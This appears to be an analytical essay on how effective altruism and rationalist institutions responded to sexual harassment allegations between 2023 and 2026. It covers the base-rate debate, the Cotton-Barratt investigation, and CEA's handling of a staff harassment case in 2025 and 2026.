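In 2026 an EA Forum author named Nathan revived the base-rate argument in *EA sexual harassment*, after a report that CEA had mishandled a harassment complaint. Nathan judged that 3 to 6 of the 19 cases of interpersonal harm that CEA's Community Health team handled in 2021 clearly involved sexual misconduct. In a community of 4,700 to 10,000 people, that is a yearly rate of 0.03 to 0.13 per cent. At Harvard, Stanford and MIT, 0.6 to 2 per cent of people a year disclosed something to the offices that handle sex discrimination complaints. Nathan concluded that the evidence didn't support the belief that EA was unusually bad.

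The two figures measure different things. One commenter pointed out that many university staff must pass on any complaint they hear, whereas someone harassed by a colleague at an EA organisation may report it to that employer and never contact CEA. Many effective altruists only donate or read online, so they have little chance of harassing anyone or being harassed at an event. John Salter first suggested multiplying Nathan's figure by about 300 to allow for such problems, then, as Nathan understood it, settled on a multiplier between 2 and 20. Multiplying by 20 gives 0.6 to 2.6 per cent, which removes EA's apparent advantage.

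Another commenter said they had received inappropriate advances at more than half of the roughly ten EA conferences they had attended, but at none of about twenty other professional conferences. They hadn't reported any of this to CEA, partly because EA mixes work with social life and they couldn't tell what the rules were. An anonymous woman who had dealt with sexual harassment inside and outside EA guessed that EA was better than average.

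She also said the comparison mattered to her because, if EA is safer than the alternatives, women who avoid it out of fear will end up in places where harassment is more likely. A commenter who had organised EA events for more than three years thought the comparison was mostly irrelevant. She wrote that effective altruists don't judge their donations or diets by what the average person does, and shouldn't judge harassment that way either. titotal thought base rates were extremely difficult to determine in any case, and that people should look instead at how organisations respond to the incidents that come to light.

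## What the institutions did, 2023 to 2026

EA institutions had begun most of their responses to the two magazine articles before the Bloomberg feature appeared. The TIME article had prompted several of these responses because it included an allegation against a man on the board of CEA's legal parent.

### February 2023

By 18 February, Catherine Low had posted the Community Health team's account of what it knew about most of the cases in the TIME article. About a year earlier, the team had heard concerns about the man who helped run the shared house in San Francisco and decided not to admit him to any more CEA events. The team hadn't known about the document in which the residents discussed the accusations. It also didn't recognise two accounts of men who had drawn women into polyamorous relationships.

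The team thought the man at Sonia Joseph's dinner might be someone CEA had already banned, and it had been in contact with another woman who accused him. But it had only recently learned about the dinner, so if they were the same man, CEA can't have banned him because of what Joseph described.

On 14 February, Low and colleagues announced their project on the experiences of women and gender minorities. They had started it in December 2022, after what Low called "a couple of very sad posts by women" on the EA Forum. They planned to begin with existing material, including survey answers, conference feedback and reports to the Community Health team. One commenter suggested also looking for people who had stopped answering the EA Survey, in case bad experiences had driven them out.

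A woman told TIME that an "influential figure in EA" had arranged for her to fly to Britain for a job interview, that she found she was expected to stay at his home, and that he made a sexual remark when she arrived. Julia Wise told the boards of both EV charities on 3 February that the man was Owen Cotton-Barratt, and he resigned from the British board on 11 February. The remaining members of that board, including Zabel and Beckstead, then announced that an independent law firm would investigate his behaviour and the Community Health team's response to it.

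Wise had known about the incident since 2021, when the woman reported it to her several years after the visit. Wise spoke to Cotton-Barratt and alerted several of his colleagues so that they could intervene if they saw something similar. Cotton-Barratt apologised to the woman, who told Wise that she felt relieved. But Wise was a friend of Cotton-Barratt, who had been on the British board since 2020, and she didn't tell the full boards about the incident until the TIME article came out. A commenter asked whether anyone would have investigated or removed him without the article. Wise hoped that she would eventually have seen there was more to do, but conceded, "it's possible I wouldn't have recognized this."

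### Three inquiries and a set of rules

CEA, CFAR, MIRI and the LessWrong team don't appear to have issued separate statements about the feature. CEA came closest, with a comment by Low in the feature's EA Forum thread, where Jason and Ivy Mazzola were arguing about who should collect data on misconduct. Low listed three inquiries: the project on women's experiences, the law firm's investigation, and the Community Health team's own review of how it had handled complaints in general, including those about Cotton-Barratt.

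None of the three was an inquiry into the feature's allegations. When EV announced the law firm's investigation, a commenter asked why it would cover only the Cotton-Barratt case and not how CEA handled sexual misconduct more widely. A broader investigation would have better matched the doubts both magazines raised.

On 5 April Low also answered a question from a commenter called lilly, who had asked after the February announcement whether the team would consider the value of someone's work when deciding whether to ban them. The team's website described a healthy community as a means to having more impact, and lilly worried that this would put people off reporting anyone important. Low replied that if the team had good reason to believe someone had committed a serious offence such as assault, it wouldn't want them at CEA events, however valuable their work. The team had also changed some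 of the website's wording.

There had been about five exceptions in thousands of conference applications over seven years. In some, the victim hadn't wanted any action, for example because she thought it would put her in more danger. In others, the assault had happened long ago and the team had strong reason to think the person was no longer a risk. These reasons are defensible, but the total number of applications doesn't show how readily the team made exceptions, because nearly all the applicants had presumably never been accused. Readers would need to know how many applicants the team believed had committed a serious offence, and Low didn't give that number.

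For lesser matters, the team did consider the value of a person's work. Low's examples were being very argumentative, or flirting in a way that made someone uncomfortable where there was no significant power difference. The team treated rumours the same way. It might advise against a borderline applicant, but if the staff choosing attendees or grant recipients valued someone highly, it would try to reduce the risk instead, for example by talking to the person about their behaviour or asking colleagues whether they had any concerns. So the answer to lilly was no for serious offences and yes for minor or poorly evidenced ones, and much depended on how the team classified a case.

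The team had much less influence outside CEA's events. It could advise grantmakers, but Low said that when its only concern was how someone behaved in person, it generally didn't try to block research funding or remote work. This limits the harm a false report can do to someone's career. It also means that a woman who avoids a man at a conference might later find that he has a grant to work in her own small field.

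### A dispute over second-hand reports

By Low's account, a woman in the Bay Area who collects reports from survivors had claimed to know of 30 incidents of rape or abuse with strong ties to EA, and 14 more that were "EA adjacent". Low replied that the team knew of no connection to EA for most of the people the woman had named to it. Four seemed to be, or to have been, involved in EA. CEA would not allow those four at its events, though most of them had never applied.

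After the feature appeared, the woman responded in *EA, Rationality, Sexual Assault, and Liability*. She said she had received two reports that a powerful man had assaulted women and silenced them, and that when she told two people who worked in EA organisations, both talked about how the story could harm their cause. Her account closely resembles what the feature's anonymous source said people had told her, though it is second-hand and untested.

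She had given CEA the man's name but hadn't answered the team's follow-up questions, and the team stopped engaging with her. She argued that CEA had the money and the duty to investigate, and that she shouldn't have to do weeks of unpaid work. A commenter thought that sharing what she knew was at least worth a try. CEA could start making enquiries with a name and a second-hand accusation, though it would need more to ban anyone. Low had described ways to make enquiries without naming the person under suspicion, but it isn't public whether the team used them in this case.

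They also disagreed about how long CEA had known of her work. She said she had messages going back to February 2019 showing that the founder of an EA organisation had passed it to CEA. Low said the team had no contact with her until about August 2022, but that someone else had earlier forwarded anonymous information she might have compiled. These accounts are mostly compatible, since CEA could have received her material years before it dealt with her directly.

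### The findings on Cotton-Barratt

The law firm, Herbert Smith Freehills, took about a year to investigate. It interviewed Cotton-Barratt, Wise, the team's head Nicole Ross, the former board member Toby Ord, and several women whom Wise knew to have had relevant dealings with Cotton-Barratt. In early 2024 the two boards published their conclusions in Effective Ventures' *EV investigation into Owen and Community Health*. The boards didn't mention any attempt to find women whom Wise didn't know about.

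The boards agreed unanimously that Cotton-Barratt had repeatedly expressed sexual or romantic interest in younger, less influential women, and that this had upset several of them. One woman had been staying at his house at the time. He kept trying to contact at least one woman after she had asked him to stop. Some of the incidents happened after Wise had privately told him that such behaviour was inappropriate. The boards called his behaviour sexual misconduct and said he should have foreseen at least part of the harm.

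The boards banned him from EV's activities until 11 February 2025, two years after he resigned. He had to complete training on sexual misconduct before taking part again, and after that he would still need the boards' permission to attend overnight events or join a coworking space. The ban didn't stop him posting on the EA Forum. EV was splitting into independent organisations, and the boards acknowledged that these would set their own policies without access to all the facts.

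Cotton-Barratt called his actions "wrong and harmful" and accepted the restrictions, although he had told the boards that the finding about repeated contact confused him. In the comments, a woman called lyra attributed his behaviour to social clumsiness and said that his support had once helped her out of a manipulative situation. Another commenter asked how the women he had upset would feel when they read praise of him there, and whether it would encourage anyone else to speak up. lyra's experience may help someone judge whether he is likely to do it again, but it doesn't affect whether the team should have acted sooner.

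Effective Ventures found that the Community Health team had made important mistakes, none of them intentional. The boards had no clear evidence that friendship had biased Wise, but nothing had required her to hand the case to someone else. She had told Ord and Ross part of what she knew, but she told Ord in his role as a staff member at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford rather than as a board member, and Ross as a CEA colleague who later became her manager. No policy said when a case had to go to the full boards. The team had also not tried hard enough to get more information from at least one of the women. The boards considered firing or suspending members of the team but decided against it. They ordered the team to write policies on conflicts of interest and on when to escalate a case, which EV's lawyers would have to approve.

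Wise apologised again and described what had already changed. On a recent difficult case, two caseworkers had written up their questions and proposals separately before agreeing on what to do. The team checked every month that it was following its new practices, and it was developing a way to get independent opinions on complaints about anyone with power over the team. These changes address the main fault in the Cotton-Barratt case, which was that so much depended on one person's judgement. A commenter welcomed them but asked what would have helped the team notice the problem before it became so damaging. Wise answered that advice from other caseworkers and managers had helped in various situations.

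The Charity Commission, the British charity regulator, had also opened an inquiry into EV UK in December 2022 because of FTX. The trustees reported the Cotton-Barratt matter to it on 12 February 2023. In *Charity Inquiry* (2024), the Commission credited the trustees with investigating promptly and reported that their investigation had found no wider problem of this kind in the charity beyond an "isolated serious incident". That description is generous, because EV's own boards had found repeated misconduct towards several women. The Commission thought the charity's revised safeguarding policies were generally adequate but could be more robust.

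### An internal report and no public one

The project on women's experiences published much less. In November 2025 a forum user asked what had happened to the plans Low and colleagues had announced almost three years earlier. Low replied that the team had analysed existing data, interviewed community members and read research on other communities. It had also written a long internal document and shared some recommendations with EA organisations and groups. Low said a public version hadn't appeared "for some bureaucratic reasons" and apologised.

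The recommendations may have done some good inside those organisations. But the team had said at the start that it might find things were really bad, or not that bad overall, and the public still doesn't know which it found.

### The rationalist side

CFAR and MIRI don't appear to have announced any changes after March 2023 to how they handle complaints. Bay Area meetup organisers don't appear to have set up a new shared system for complaints either. The changes CFAR made after its 2018 case came years before the feature.

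In early 2023, before or around the time of the feature, a forum user named Keerthana, apparently Keerthana Gopalakrishnan, raised CFAR's processes with Low. Low knew nothing about them and suggested that she write to CFAR. On LessWrong, a commenter in Berkeley who had no official role offered to listen to people's worries and pass them on to someone in authority. When the female AI researcher wrote there that she had experienced abuse, another user apologised and directed her to CEA's Community Health team. That was probably the most useful advice available, but her complaint was about the rationalist community, and CEA, an EA organisation, had no authority over rationalist events.

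Rationalists continued to write about what had gone wrong in their community. In 2025 Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, published an essay in the magazine Asterisk about harmful groups that had formed within the community. Essays like this may help people recognise and leave such groups, but people with complaints still need someone whose job is to receive them.

### A harassment case inside CEA

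On 27 February 2026 Frances, a former CEA employee who had worked on its main conferences for three years, published *CEA's response to sexual harassment*. She wrote that in November 2024 a colleague she calls Riley produced a document that included speculation about her mental health and a sexualised description of an assault unrelated to CEA. He sent it to five people, including CEA's chief executive, Zachary Robinson, and at least 11 of the roughly 50 staff eventually had access to it. Frances found out only because a recipient told her informally. As she understood it, the Community Health team tried to step in, but CEA told it to stay out of a human resources matter.

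About nine months after Riley wrote the document, Frances made a formal complaint. In October 2025 CEA told her that outside lawyers considered the document harassment. Riley kept his job, and CEA ordered the two to have no contact, though they still worked in the same office. Frances said staff suggested "designated walking paths" and "assigned meal times". She resigned and appealed to the board. The board appointed an investigator, who found that the document was sexual harassment under Britain's Equality Act and that CEA hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Frances later added that the investigator saw no evidence that managers had knowingly ignored sexual harassment.

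She also pointed out that CEA had already updated its anti-harassment policy after an earlier mishandled case, evidently Cotton-Barratt's, which Robinson had discussed publicly in 2024. She wrote that if that update hadn't been enough, "perhaps policies aren't the problem."

Robinson apologised on 3 March and said that his own inaction was part of the harm. He said that Riley had given the document to human resources as a complaint about a colleague, and that staff had focused so much on their duty to keep the complaint confidential and avoid retaliating against Riley that they failed to act on what Riley had written about Frances. Robinson said that CEA should have investigated before Frances asked it to. Riley had left, CEA had a new human resources manager, and staff training had begun. Robinson doubted that standard training would be enough and said that legal limits kept him from saying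 more.

Frances didn't accept that a document shared with 11 people was a confidential complaint, or that following procedure could explain why nobody had acted. One commenter partly defended CEA, arguing that Riley had done most of the inappropriate sharing and that human resources staff were right to show the document to the chief operating officer and the legal team. Even if that is so, Robinson's explanation is weak, because an employer can protect someone's right to complain and still forbid him to describe a colleague's assault when he does. The explanation also covers only the months before Frances complained, not CEA's decision to keep Riley on after outside lawyers had called the document harassment.

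The case shows that improving how CEA handled complaints from the community hadn't fixed how it treated its own staff. Senior staff had the document for about nine months before anyone investigated what it said about Frances. The case doesn't show that the Community Health team's new practices failed, because by Frances's account CEA kept the team out.

Frances credited CEA with agreeing to a settlement without a confidentiality clause and never trying to stop her from writing. But she asked Robinson whether CEA had become so much more responsive after the appeal because the investigator's findings had persuaded its leaders, because she had told the board that she intended to go public, or because a respected senior man in the community had contacted Robinson on her behalf. She said she no longer expected an answer.
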